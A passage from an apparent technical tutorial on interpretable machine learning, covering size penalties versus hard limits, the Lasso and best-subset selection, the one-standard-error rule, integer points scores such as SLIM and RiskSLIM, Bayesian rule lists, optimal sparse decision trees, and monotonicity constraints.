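λ ← max(0, λ + η × (complexity − k))

Here η is a step size. The penalty strength rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under. In their timing test, this made a sparsity-constrained run take 1.6% longer.

They also argue that a limit makes people more accountable, because raising it from five rules to eight visibly changes the requirement, while lowering the penalty weight λ has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. This seems right where a committee or regulator has agreed on a size. The argument is weaker when nobody knows what size readers can manage, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often more natural for a proxy with no clear threshold.

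Tree researchers have a different reason to like penalties. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) observes that most programs for optimal trees limit the depth, although nobody knows the best depth in advance, and that among trees of the same depth, one with fewer leaves is preferable. With a depth limit of three, the algorithm will pick a tree with eight leaves over one with five even if it is only slightly more accurate. Limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth largely avoids this objection, though.

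### A model that no penalty can select

Suppose that the best trees with 2, 4, 8 and 20 leaves have errors of 20%, 14%, 11% and 10%. With a penalty on leaves, the larger of two trees wins when the error it saves exceeds λ times the number of leaves it adds. The switches therefore come at these values:

- from 2 leaves to 4 at λ = (0.20 − 0.14)/2 = 0.03
- from 4 leaves to 8 at λ = (0.14 − 0.11)/4 = 0.0075
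- from 8 leaves to 20 at λ = (0.11 − 0.10)/12 ≈ 0.0008

Any λ between 0.0075 and 0.03 gives the four-leaf tree, so tripling the penalty can leave the tree unchanged, but a slight change that takes λ outside this range can double the tree's size.

Now add a six-leaf tree with an error of 12.8%. It is more accurate than the four-leaf tree and smaller than the eight-leaf tree, and if readers can manage six leaves it is the one to use. A limit of six leaves selects it immediately. No value of λ does. To beat the four-leaf tree, which has 1.2 points more error and two fewer leaves, it needs λ below 0.006. To beat the eight-leaf tree, which has 1.8 points less error and two more leaves, it needs λ above 0.009. These conditions contradict each other. Even at λ = 0.0075, where the four-leaf and eight-leaf trees tie, the six-leaf tree comes third:

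| Leaves | Error | Error + 0.0075 × leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.215 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.170 |
| 6 | 12.8% | 0.173 |
| 8 | 11% | 0.170 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.250 |

On a graph of error against leaves, the straight line from the four-leaf tree to the eight-leaf tree passes through 12.5% at six leaves, and the six-leaf tree lies above it. A penalty trades error against leaves at a fixed rate. At any such rate, either the four-leaf or the eight-leaf tree has a lower total of error plus penalty than the six-leaf tree, so no value of λ selects the six-leaf tree. If its error were 12.4%, it would lie below the line and some values of λ would select it.

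Ramirez and colleagues state that a fixed penalty can reach only the points on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve. In their continuous example, they minimise cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below a limit. Every penalty strength gives a solution at one end of the range, although the right answer lies in between. Adjusting λ automatically wouldn't necessarily help with the trees. If each step found the exact best tree for the current λ, the result would switch between four leaves, which is under the limit, and eight, which is over it.

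A full set of size-limited solutions contains every solution a penalty could find. *MurTree* (2020), an algorithm for optimal trees, uses this fact to solve the penalised problem through a series of searches with a capped number of nodes. Once we have the best tree of each size, we can work out which one any λ would select. If we only try values of λ, we may miss the six-leaf tree.

A penalty still implies some limits. If λ is 0.01, the four-leaf tree has an objective of 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. A tree with 19 leaves would have a penalty of 0.19 before counting any errors, so the best tree has at most 18. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) uses this bound to narrow its search. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* also shows that the best tree never splits a group containing less than a share 2λ of the data. With two classes, a single leaf is wrong about at most half of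 its group, so splitting a group with under 2% of the data would reduce the overall error by less than the 0.01 that an extra leaf adds to the objective. A person can use this limit to choose a starting value for λ.

### Counting coefficients or adding them up

In linear models, the natural measure of size is the number of non-zero coefficients, known as L0. Limiting it to *k* is called best-subset selection. The Lasso uses L1, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, although readers care much more about the number of terms.

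Researchers use L1 because it is far easier to optimise than L0. The L0 count stays flat as a coefficient shrinks and drops by one only when the coefficient reaches zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the coefficient. The algorithm has to compare subsets of features instead, and there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight out of 100. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. L1 falls steadily as a coefficient shrinks, and squared error plus an L1 penalty is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest.

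The cost of L1 is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale. Let *z* be a coefficient from ordinary least squares. Its penalised value *w* minimises ½(z − w)² plus the penalty, which gives:

- **L1:** w = z moved towards zero by λ, or exactly zero if |z| ≤ λ
- **L0:** w = z unchanged if |z| > √(2λ), and zero otherwise

With λ = 0.5 and least-squares coefficients of 3, 1.2 and 0.4, L1 gives 2.5, 0.7 and 0, while L0 gives 3, 1.2 and 0. Both drop the weakest feature, but L1 also shrinks the other two coefficients by 0.5 because it pulls every coefficient towards zero with the same strength.

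This shrinkage affects how many features the Lasso keeps. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) tuned each method for the lowest validation error and found that the Lasso consistently kept more features. A penalty strong enough to produce a shorter model also shrank the useful coefficients too much, so the most accurate setting was a weaker penalty that let in extra features. Tuning the Lasso for accuracy can therefore produce a longer formula than the data require.

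Shrinkage can help when data are noisy because it makes the estimates more stable. Hastie and colleagues found the Lasso more accurate than best-subset selection when the signal was weak and less accurate when it was strong. In one set of simulations with 500 examples and 100 features, the two methods were equally accurate when the features could explain about 30% of the variation in the target. Hastie and colleagues consider 20% more typical of noisy observational data, so the Lasso's advantage applies to many real problems.

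They recommend the *relaxed lasso*, which uses the Lasso to choose the features and then partly or wholly undoes the shrinkage:

w = γ × (Lasso coefficient) + (1 − γ) × (least-squares coefficient on the chosen features)

The method uses validation data to choose γ, which lies between 0 and 1. In nearly all the simulations, it was at least as accurate as every other method, and its models were as short as those from best-subset selection except when the signal was weak. It is a better default than the plain Lasso for someone who wants a short formula.

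Speed used to be the decisive argument for the Lasso. In the same simulations, a series of Lasso models took about 0.01 seconds. Best-subset selection took about two hours for 50 subset sizes, and the solver could prove only about 18 of its 50 answers optimal within the time allowed. *A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* (2020) describes later algorithms that are at least ten times faster, and reports that adding some shrinkage also improves L0 models. *Robust subset selection* (2020) points out that best-subset selection is also convenient because *k* sets the number of features directly, which the Lasso's λ does not.

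The L1 sum also depends on units, since a coefficient per gram is a thousandth of the same coefficient per kilogram. The glmnet package, which is standard software for fitting the Lasso, therefore rescales all features before training. According to its guide, the Lasso tends to pick one of several correlated features and discard the rest. The elastic net, which combines L1 with a penalty on squared coefficients, tends to keep or drop such a group together, so the resulting formula is longer but less arbitrary.

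### Sweep the control and choose a point

Nobody can tell in advance what a given λ will produce, so researchers usually train models across the whole range of λ values and compare them.

1. **Set aside a test set** and leave it alone until the end.
2. **List the settings.** For a limit, these are whole numbers. For the Lasso, glmnet starts at the smallest λ that makes every coefficient zero and by default tries up to 100 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For tree pruning, scikit-learn's *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning* shows how to get the exact values at which the tree changes.
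3. **Cross-validate.** Divide the remaining data into K parts, or folds, often five or ten. For each setting, train on all folds but one, measure the error on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has had its turn. Record the average error and the size of the model.
4. **Plot error against size.** A plot against λ hides the long stretches where the model stays the same.
5. **Choose a point**, refit at that setting on all the data except the test set, and measure the error on the test set once.

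Training error is no use for this choice. In the scikit-learn example, which classifies breast tumours, an unpruned tree is 100% accurate on the training data but 88% accurate on other data, and pruning improves its accuracy on the other data. The example uses the penalty with the highest *test* accuracy, which is fine for a demonstration but slightly overstates the chosen tree's accuracy. The procedure above keeps a separate test set to avoid this.

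The lowest point on the curve is the obvious choice for accuracy. For a shorter model, many people use the *one-standard-error rule*, which Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984 for choosing the size of a tree. It selects the simplest model that satisfies:

average error ≤ lowest average error + SE, where SE = (standard deviation of the fold errors)/√K

The standard error (SE) estimates how much the average would vary by chance, and the formula uses the SE of the model with the lowest error. In the invented tree example, an SE of 1.5 points would put the threshold at 11.5%, so the rule would select eight leaves instead of 20. With about four times as much data, the SE might fall to 0.75 points and the rule would select 20 leaves again, even though that tree would be no easier to read.

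The rule shortens some models much more than others. In one of glmnet's examples, it cuts the model from 9 coefficients to 8 but raises the estimated error from 1.063 to 1.164, which is too much added error for removing one coefficient. On Boston house price data, *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) reports an average of 8 features instead of 11. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule halved the size of the model.

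The rule's statistical basis is weak. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) notes that no principle favors a threshold of one standard error, and that a conventional 5% significance test would correspond to about 1.6 standard errors. The estimated standard error may also be wrong, because the models for different folds share most of their training data and their errors are not independent. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* found that these estimates were off by 50% to 100% in various simulations. It also found that the rule usually identified the relevant features better than the lowest-error setting but often predicted worse.

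The rule also ignores how similarly two models behave on the same folds. Suppose a large model has fold errors of 8, 9, 11, 13 and 14%, and a small one has 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15%. The averages are 11% and 12%, and the large model's SE is 1.14 points, so the rule treats the two as nearly indistinguishable and selects the small model, even though it is one point worse on every fold. *Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem in nuclear physics, where the original rule significantly underestimated the number of resonances in the data. A modified rule that allows for the correlation between models' errors gave a much better count. A simple version of this check is to look at the differences between two models' errors fold by fold.

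It is also easy to apply the wrong formula. scikit-learn's *Balance model complexity and cross-validated score* presents the rule with a classifier of handwritten digits but subtracts a full standard deviation over 30 random splits. The best model has 55 components and scores 0.9717, with a standard deviation of 0.0093, so the threshold is about 0.962 and the code selects 25 components. Dividing by √30 gives a standard error of 0.0017 and a threshold of 0.970, which only the models with 45 and 55 components reach. (The random splits overlap, so this figure is rough too.)

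The rule is a reasonable way to avoid complexity that the data don't support, but it uses no information about readers. If the people who need the model say they can use six leaves and accept up to three points of extra error, the choice should be based on those limits, which in the invented example means choosing the six-leaf tree.

### Signs that the choice is unstable

Cross-validation assigns examples to folds at random, so a second run can select a different model from the same data. In an example from glmnet's guide, the error on one small dataset was lowest at λ = 0.063 in the default run and at λ = 0.076 in a run with 20 folds. The glmnet manual recommends running the procedure many times and averaging the error curves.

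Averaging over folds removes the randomness of how the data were split, but the result still depends on which data were sampled. Refitting on random resamples, as with an ordinary transparent model, shows how much the model's size and features vary for this reason. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) similarly plots the range of model sizes over ten folds next to the error. If the size jumps between four leaves and eight, λ is probably close to a switching point. For example, the invented data give four leaves when λ is 0.008, but if the eight-leaf tree's error fell from 11% to 10.7%, the switching point would rise to 0.00825, above the current λ, and the larger tree would win. Moving λ to the middle of the range between switching points or limiting the number of leaves fixes this.

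Sometimes the model's size stays the same across resamples while its features change. Adjusting λ won't help then, because several different models of that size fit about equally well. Choosing a simpler model doesn't reliably fix this either. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) reports that Breiman and colleagues found the one-standard-error rule made their choice of trees more stable. But in simulations based on the Boston data, the features the rule selected were closer to the right ones on average than those from the lowest-error setting, and varied more from run to run.

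## Limit the size of scores, rule lists and trees

Points scores, rule lists and decision trees can be short enough to print on an index card. Older methods fit a larger model and then round or prune it, but newer algorithms for each family search directly for the best small model. Much of the research is about ways to skip most of this search, because it can take hours.

### Points scores with whole numbers

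Doctors have long used scores that they can add up in their heads. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose those points. Other scores come from rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression, which can make the model much worse. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model fitted with an L1 penalty, whose coefficients are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the strongest feature counts the same as each of the next two, and the last three drop out of the model.

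SLIM searches for whole-number points from the start. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, minimise:

share of examples misclassified + C₀ × (number of features used) + ε × (sum of the absolute values of the points)

The points must be whole numbers within a set range, such as −10 to 10. C₀ sets the strength of the L0 penalty. Because the first term is plain classification error, C₀ is exactly the most training accuracy that SLIM will give up to remove a feature. With 1,922 patients, a C₀ of 0.01 equals 19.2 patients, so a feature stays only if the best score that uses it classifies at least 20 more patients correctly than the best score without it. Unlike in the Lasso, the L1 term only breaks ties, because its weight ε is too small to lower accuracy or add a feature. For example, the scores x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ make the same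 predictions, and the L1 term selects the one with smaller points.

Ustun and Rudin turn this into an *integer program*, a problem with linear formulas and whole-number variables. It has a yes-or-no variable for whether each patient is misclassified and another for whether each feature is used. Inequalities relate these variables to the points. For example, −10α ≤ points ≤ 10α forces a feature's points to zero when its variable α is 0.

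A standard solver uses *branch and bound*. It first drops the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy and gives a value that no whole-number score can beat. It then divides the problem into cases, such as "at most two points for age" and "at least three points for age", and solves each the same way. If the best possible value in a case is no better than that of a score already found, the solver discards the case. When no cases are left, the best score found is provably optimal.

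The same variables make it easy to add requirements. For example, limiting the sum of the α's to five limits the model to five features. If a feature is missing for M of the N patients, Ustun and Rudin suggest raising its penalty by M/N, so that the model uses the feature only if it improves accuracy enough to make up for the guessed values.

### A sleep apnea score, worked by hand

The sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital needed a score to screen patients for obstructive sleep apnea. Its doctors asked for at most five features, a false-alarm rate of at most 20%, and no points that contradicted known risk factors. Ustun and Rudin had 33 yes-or-no features for 1,922 patients, 77% of whom had apnea. An hour of computing produced this score:

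| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A total above 1 predicts apnea. A man of 45 with a body mass index of 33 and normal blood pressure has 2 points, so the prediction is apnea. A woman of 64 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 27 also has 2 points (4 + 4 − 6), so her prediction is the same.

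Even the doctors who helped to build this five-row score misread it when they summarised it as a rule. Their rule predicted apnea for men with any one of the three risk factors, and for women with a body mass index of at least 40 and either high blood pressure or an age of 60 or over. The rule is right for men but wrong for women, because it leaves out the 64-year-old above.

In tenfold cross-validation, the scores detected 61.4% of apnea cases with a false-alarm rate of 20.9%. Ustun and Rudin also tried 39,000 combinations of settings for the Lasso. Only 4.8% met all three requirements, and the best of these detected 29.3% of cases. Without the size limit, the Lasso needed at least eight features to match SLIM. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but doesn't remove them, detected 66.0% with 30 features and about the same false-alarm rate. The limits therefore lowered detection by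 less than five percentage points, and the 30-feature ridge model still missed about a third of the cases.

The solver can enforce the 20% limit on the false-alarm rate only on the training data, so the rate on new patients went over it, reaching 30.4% in the worst fold. A limit on errors therefore needs a safety margin, unlike a limit on the number of features, which always holds.

### From a yes or no to a risk

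SLIM counts mistakes at a single threshold, so its totals don't translate into probabilities. RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) present in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, keeps the whole-number points and the L0 penalty but replaces the count of mistakes with the logistic loss. As in logistic regression, a patient's total *s*, including a fixed starting value, is the log-odds of the outcome. The loss is:

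log(1 + e^(−s)) if the outcome happens, and log(1 + e^s) if it doesn't

For a patient who stays healthy, the loss is 1.31 if the total is 1 and 3.05 if the total is 3, because the higher total wrongly predicts the outcome with more confidence. Minimising this loss favours scores that are *calibrated*, meaning that about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome.

The loss is now a curve, but solvers for integer programs need straight lines, so RiskSLIM approximates the curve from below with tangents. An ordinary version solves the approximate problem, adds a tangent at the solution, and repeats, but each round is harder than the last. On artificial data with 50,000 examples and 20 features, it stalled in round 86 and still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin instead add the tangents during a single branch-and-bound search. On the same data, their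 search came within 10% of the best objective in nine minutes and found the optimal score in just under four hours.

They argue that it is worth waiting for a *certificate of optimality*, a proof that no other allowed score has a lower objective on the training data. If a five-feature score has a certificate but is too inaccurate, the requirements are too strict and one has to be relaxed. Without a certificate, the score could also be inaccurate because the search missed a better one.

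In practice, RiskSLIM often can't prove that its scores are optimal in a reasonable time. Liu and colleagues gave it 15 minutes per model, and it ran out of time on reoffending data for models with more than two features and on credit data from FICO for models with more than one. Their own algorithm, FasterRisk, finishes within minutes but doesn't prove optimality. It adds features one at a time while keeping the ten best partial models, swaps single features to find alternatives, and then rounds the coefficients one by one, accounting for the rounding already done.

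FasterRisk also multiplies the coefficients by various constants before rounding. In RiskSLIM, one point always multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, which is a coarse step. In one of FasterRisk's scores for breast lesions, one point multiplies the odds by about 1.36. Users still see small whole numbers, and only the table that converts totals into risks changes. Liu and colleagues credit this finer scale with producing scores that were more accurate than RiskSLIM's.

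### Rule lists that prefer to be short

A points score adds the same amount for a risk factor whatever else is true of the patient, which can be too simple. In CHA₂DS₂-VASc, an extension of CHADS₂ with three more risk factors, the calibrated stroke risk is 9.6% for a total of 7 but only 6.7% for 8. Letham, Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that adding up the factors is a poor model of stroke risk in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015). Their Bayesian Rule Lists can treat combinations of conditions separately.

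The algorithm works in three stages:

1. **Mine the rules.** A standard program lists every combination of conditions that is common enough and short enough, such as "diabetes and heart disease".
2. **Set the priors.** The user chooses an expected number of rules and an expected number of conditions per rule. Each is the mean of a Poisson distribution. Within each rule length, all mined rules are equally likely.
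3. **Sample lists.** Starting from a random list, the algorithm repeatedly proposes to move, add or remove a rule. It accepts or rejects each change according to how probable the new list is given the data and the priors, so the order of the rules comes from the search too.

The algorithm then averages the lengths of the sampled lists and selects the most probable list of about that length. Letham and colleagues do not select the list that is most probable overall because it may be much too short.

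The reason is in the priors. With an expected length of three, adding a fourth rule lowers the Poisson log prior by only 0.29, as it does in Bayesian Or's of And's. But the prior probability is also divided among all the rules that could fill the new position. If there are 2,200 candidates of the same length, choosing one of them lowers the log prior by another log 2,200, or about 7.7. Most of the pressure towards short lists therefore comes from the number of mined rules, which most users would not think of as a setting that controls length.

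Each rule's probability comes from the training examples that reach it. With two classes and the usual prior, the probability is (examples with the outcome + 1) / (all examples + 2). No iris in the data reaches the last line of Burkart and Huber's iris list, so its 50% chance of *setosa*, (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), comes from the prior alone.

### The stroke study

Letham and colleagues used insurance records for 12,586 people with atrial fibrillation, covering the year before and the year after diagnosis. In the second year, 14% had a stroke. The features were age, sex and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions. Rules could have at most two conditions, which left about 2,200 candidates, and the priors expected three rules with one condition each. One of the resulting lists was:

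| Check in this order | Stroke risk |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| Mini-stroke | 23.8% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

The list has six rules and a default, although the prior's expected length was three rules. All five cross-validation folds gave lists of this length. Data on thousands of patients can outweigh a prior, so anyone who needs a guaranteed maximum length also has to impose a limit.

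| Method | AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.677 | none |
| CART | 0.704 | 13 minutes |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | none |
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 21 minutes |
| Logistic regression with L1 | 0.767 | 3 seconds |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 11.6 hours |
| Average over sampled lists | 0.775 | 21 minutes |

The single list beat both medical scores, but it had the advantage of learning from the same insurance database that supplied the test patients. The stroke risks for CHADS₂ came from 1,733 patients in another programme. The average over many lists was as accurate as a random forest, but nobody can read thousands of lists at once. The logistic regression was more accurate than the single list and took seconds to train. Letham and colleagues don't count it as interpretable, although Burkart and Huber would if it was sparse.

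The order of the list makes it harder to read than it looks. The 4.6% for people aged 70 or under applies only to those with none of the conditions above. The risks also don't fall steadily, since 15.8% comes before 16.0% and 4.6% before 8.7%. Falling rule lists, which Fulton Wang and Cynthia Rudin introduced in 2015, require the risk to fall from each rule to the next, so that the patients in most danger come first. Interpretable decision sets, a 2016 method by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, drop the order and penalise the number, length and overlap of rules, so that people can read each rule by itself.

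### Why growing a tree step by step can fail

Letham and colleagues also tested their method on finished games of noughts and crosses, where the task is to tell whether X has won. There are eight ways to get three in a row. The method found all eight and made no mistakes, while CART was 90% accurate. The method had an advantage, since its priors favoured lists of eight rules with three conditions each, as in the correct answer. But a decision tree can also represent this answer perfectly, and CART didn't find that tree.

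For example, suppose a machine fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the state of one valve leaves the chance of failure at 50%, so splitting on either valve gains nothing, and CART will start with any other feature that correlates even faintly with failure. Yet a tree that checks one valve and then the other has four leaves and no errors. Pruning doesn't help, because it can only remove splits that CART has already made.

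*Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* introduced OSDT, an algorithm that evaluates whole trees and minimises the training error plus λ for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, the first valve split adds a penalty of 0.01 without reducing the error. The next two splits add 0.02 and remove the entire 50% error. An algorithm that requires every split to reduce the error by at least λ would stop before the first one. OSDT allows a split that reduces the error by less than λ, as long as the tree also splits at least one of the new leaves.

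Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many possible trees. With 20 yes-or-no features, *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* counts about 940 million trees up to depth three and 9 × 10²⁸ up to depth four. Nobody can check them all, so the algorithm has to prove that most of them can't be the best.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has an objective of 0.18. The search reaches a tree with five leaves, keeps three of them fixed and considers splitting the other two. If the three fixed leaves misclassify 12.5% of the data, every larger tree that keeps them has at least six leaves and an objective of at least 0.125 + 0.06 = 0.185. The search can skip all of those trees because 0.185 is worse than 0.18. It can also raise this lower bound by counting examples that have identical features but different labels, because every tree misclassifies some of them.

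OSDT's successor, GOSDT, saves more time by storing solutions for groups of examples. The machines with both valves open form the same group whichever valve the tree checks first, so GOSDT finds the best subtree for them only once. For each group, it also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the objective it minimizes. If the lower bound after splitting on one feature is higher than the upper bound after splitting on another, it rules out the first feature.

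When the bounds for the whole dataset meet, the tree has a certificate that no other tree built from the same questions has a lower objective on the training data at that λ. The certificate doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases or show that the tree is the only good one.

### Near-optimal trees in seconds

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier comparisons that optimal trees, found by full search, are on average one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to ten points more accurate on some datasets.

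The SPLIT algorithm is based on the observation that in near-optimal trees, greedy splits tend to appear near the leaves but not near the top. It therefore searches only the first few levels thoroughly, such as the first two in a tree of depth five, and assumes greedy splits below them. Once it has chosen the top of the tree, it replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees.

A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one level ahead. It tries each possible first split, completes each tree greedily, keeps the best first split, and then does the same within each branch. This solves the valve problem, because once the tree has split on one valve, the other determines whether there is a fault, and the greedy algorithm splits on it. LicketySPLIT could still fail on a machine whose faults depend on three valves in the same way.

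On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one, and all three performed similarly on test data. The other datasets included reoffending and credit data with about 10,000 examples each. SPLIT and LicketySPLIT lost their speed advantage when the penalty was so strong that it allowed only tiny trees, since every method then finished in about a second. For trees of depth six, Babbar and colleagues left out GOSDT and MurTree because they took too long.

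LicketySPLIT is a sensible next step when CART's tree is too large or inaccurate, because it takes little extra time. The full search is worth running when someone needs proof that no tree of the agreed kind would do better, for example to show a regulator. Babbar and colleagues cite a survey in which people found deep trees easier to interpret than shallow ones with the same number of leaves, which is another reason to limit leaves rather than depth.

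### Cut-offs that the search never considers

Most of these algorithms accept only yes-or-no features, so an analyst must first turn measurements such as age or petal width into such features. Burkart and Huber's larger iris tree splits petal width at 1.75 cm. If the analyst had offered only "over 1 cm" and "over 2 cm", no algorithm could have found that split, and the resulting tree would still have had a certificate. The stroke study used age cut-offs of 50, 60, 70 and 80, so its lists could not use the cut-off of 75 in CHADS₂.

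Offering every possible cut-off avoids the problem but slows the search, since a feature measured on 10,000 people can have almost 10,000 cut-offs. Babbar and colleagues use a method from *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, which takes the cut-offs from a larger ensemble of trees trained beforehand. Its guarantees are relative to that ensemble, not to the original measurements.

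Other algorithms search the measurements directly. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses the fact that nearby cut-offs give similar results. Moving a cut-off past ten people changes the lowest possible number of errors by at most ten. If the best tree so far makes 100 errors and a certain cut-off leads to at least 120, the search can skip every cut-off fewer than 20 people away from it. Quant-BnB, an earlier algorithm that rules out whole ranges of cut-offs, works only up to depth three, according to Babbar and colleagues. *ArborEnum* (2026) looks for all the near-optimal trees on continuous features, using approximations to keep the search manageable.

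### Many good models, and models that are too small

There are often many near-optimal trees. With λ set to 0.02, Babbar and colleagues counted the trees whose objective was within 0.01 of the best, and found 27 for the reoffending data and at least 528 for the credit data. A certificate shows that a tree is optimal, but its advantage over the other trees may be too small to matter.

Models that are about equally accurate can still give the same person different risks. Liu and colleagues print two scores for the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test data. One has a row for an oval shape, and the other has a row for an age of 45 or over. For a 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion and a clear border, the first gives a risk of 6.0% and the second gives 9.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest letting experts choose from a pool of such scores, which makes good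 use of the experts' knowledge. But by default, FasterRisk's pool can include models with a loss up to 30% above the best, so the experts need to see each score's accuracy as well as its rows.

Burkart and Huber warn that a model can be too sparse to describe the data well, and rare cases are the first it leaves out. In the apnea data, a condition that affects 15 patients can improve accuracy by at most 15/1,922, or 0.8%, so a SLIM score with C₀ = 0.01 will never include it just to classify those patients correctly, however serious it is. A tree with the same penalty won't split a group of fewer than 2% of the patients, and Bayesian Rule Lists discard rare combinations before the search begins. SLIM allows a different C₀ for each feature, so a doctor who knows that a rare condition is dangerous can lower its C₀ to keep it in the score.

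## Require effects to run in the expected direction and use the field's own vocabulary

A short model can still contain something its readers know to be wrong. The doctors who needed the sleep apnea score wanted at most five features, but they also ruled out points that contradicted known risk factors. Two general-purpose techniques similarly limit a model's content rather than its size. Monotonicity constraints fix the direction of an effect, and ontologies influence which terms a model uses.

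### What a monotone effect guarantees

A model f is monotone non-decreasing in a feature xᵢ if raising that feature, while all the others stay the same, never lowers the prediction:

xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ implies f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) ≤ f(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ)

For a non-increasing effect, the second inequality is reversed. A bank might require its estimate of default risk to be non-decreasing in the number of missed payments. Of two otherwise identical applicants, the one who missed more payments then never gets a lower estimate.

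In a linear model, a monotonicity constraint only fixes the sign of a weight. In an additive model, it keeps a feature's curve from reversing direction. An ensemble of several hundred monotone trees is still a black box, but if it scores credit applications, its users know that missing another payment could not have helped any applicant.

### Removing a noisy dip

Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers for each number of missed payments:

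| Missed payments | Share who defaulted | Closest non-decreasing shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |

*Isotonic regression* finds the non-decreasing values with the smallest total squared change from the original values. Here it replaces 12% and 8% with their average, 10%, for a total of 2² + 2² = 8. Raising the 8% to 12%, or lowering the 12% to 8%, would give a total of 4² = 16. If 300 borrowers had missed one payment and 100 had missed two, both values would become the weighted average, 11%.

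With 100 borrowers in each group, the standard error of the difference between 12% and 8% is about 4.2 points, so the four-point dip could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, and the dip would almost certainly be real. Isotonic regression returns 5%, 10% and 10% in both cases, so you can't tell from the fitted values whether it removed noise or a real difference between the groups.

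Dips like this are common even when the true relationship has none. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) simulated data from a monotone function of two features and found violations of monotonicity in 5.4% of cases for one feature and 21.6% for the other. Noise causes the most problems where an effect flattens out and examples are few.

### Before, during or after training

An analyst can correct the data before training. *Monotonic classification* (2018) gives the example of two students, one of whom did no better than the other in any of 22 assessments but received a higher final grade. Relabelling or removing one of them makes the data consistent. A model trained on the corrected data may still have dips between the training examples or beyond them.

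Isotonic regression can also repair a finished model if the effect is a single curve. This is harder when features interact, because the repair has to hold for every combination of the other features. Most methods therefore enforce the direction during training.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) explains how XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used libraries for boosted trees, enforce monotonicity by restricting splits and bounding leaf values. Suppose a tree splits on missed payments and gives a value of 0.1 to applicants with at most two and 0.5 to those with more. The library allows this split but would reject it if the values were reversed. A later split on income could still give 0.7 to poor applicants with few missed payments, while those with many get 0.5. To prevent this, the library also sets a limit, such as the midpoint of 0.3, and keeps every leaf for the first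 group at or below it and every leaf for the second group at or above it. Each tree is then monotone, so their sum is too.

The oldest method for neural networks is to make all the weights non-negative. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function, the *activation*, to the result. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof that, if the activation never decreases, raising an input can't lower the network's output. When an input rises, no weighted sum in the first layer can fall, so no activation in that layer can fall either. The same argument applies to every later layer. To keep the weights non-negative, the method trains unconstrained numbers and uses their squares as the weights.

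But such a network may not be able to represent the right curve. The most common activation, ReLU, is max(0, z), which is flat up to zero and then rises. A sum of such curves with non-negative weights can get steeper as the input grows, but it can never level off. A lender may well need a curve that levels off, since the first missed payment can matter more than the tenth. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that researchers used to rely on S-shaped activations for this reason. Networks that use these are harder to train, and their output stays within fixed limits, so they can't continue a trend beyond the data.

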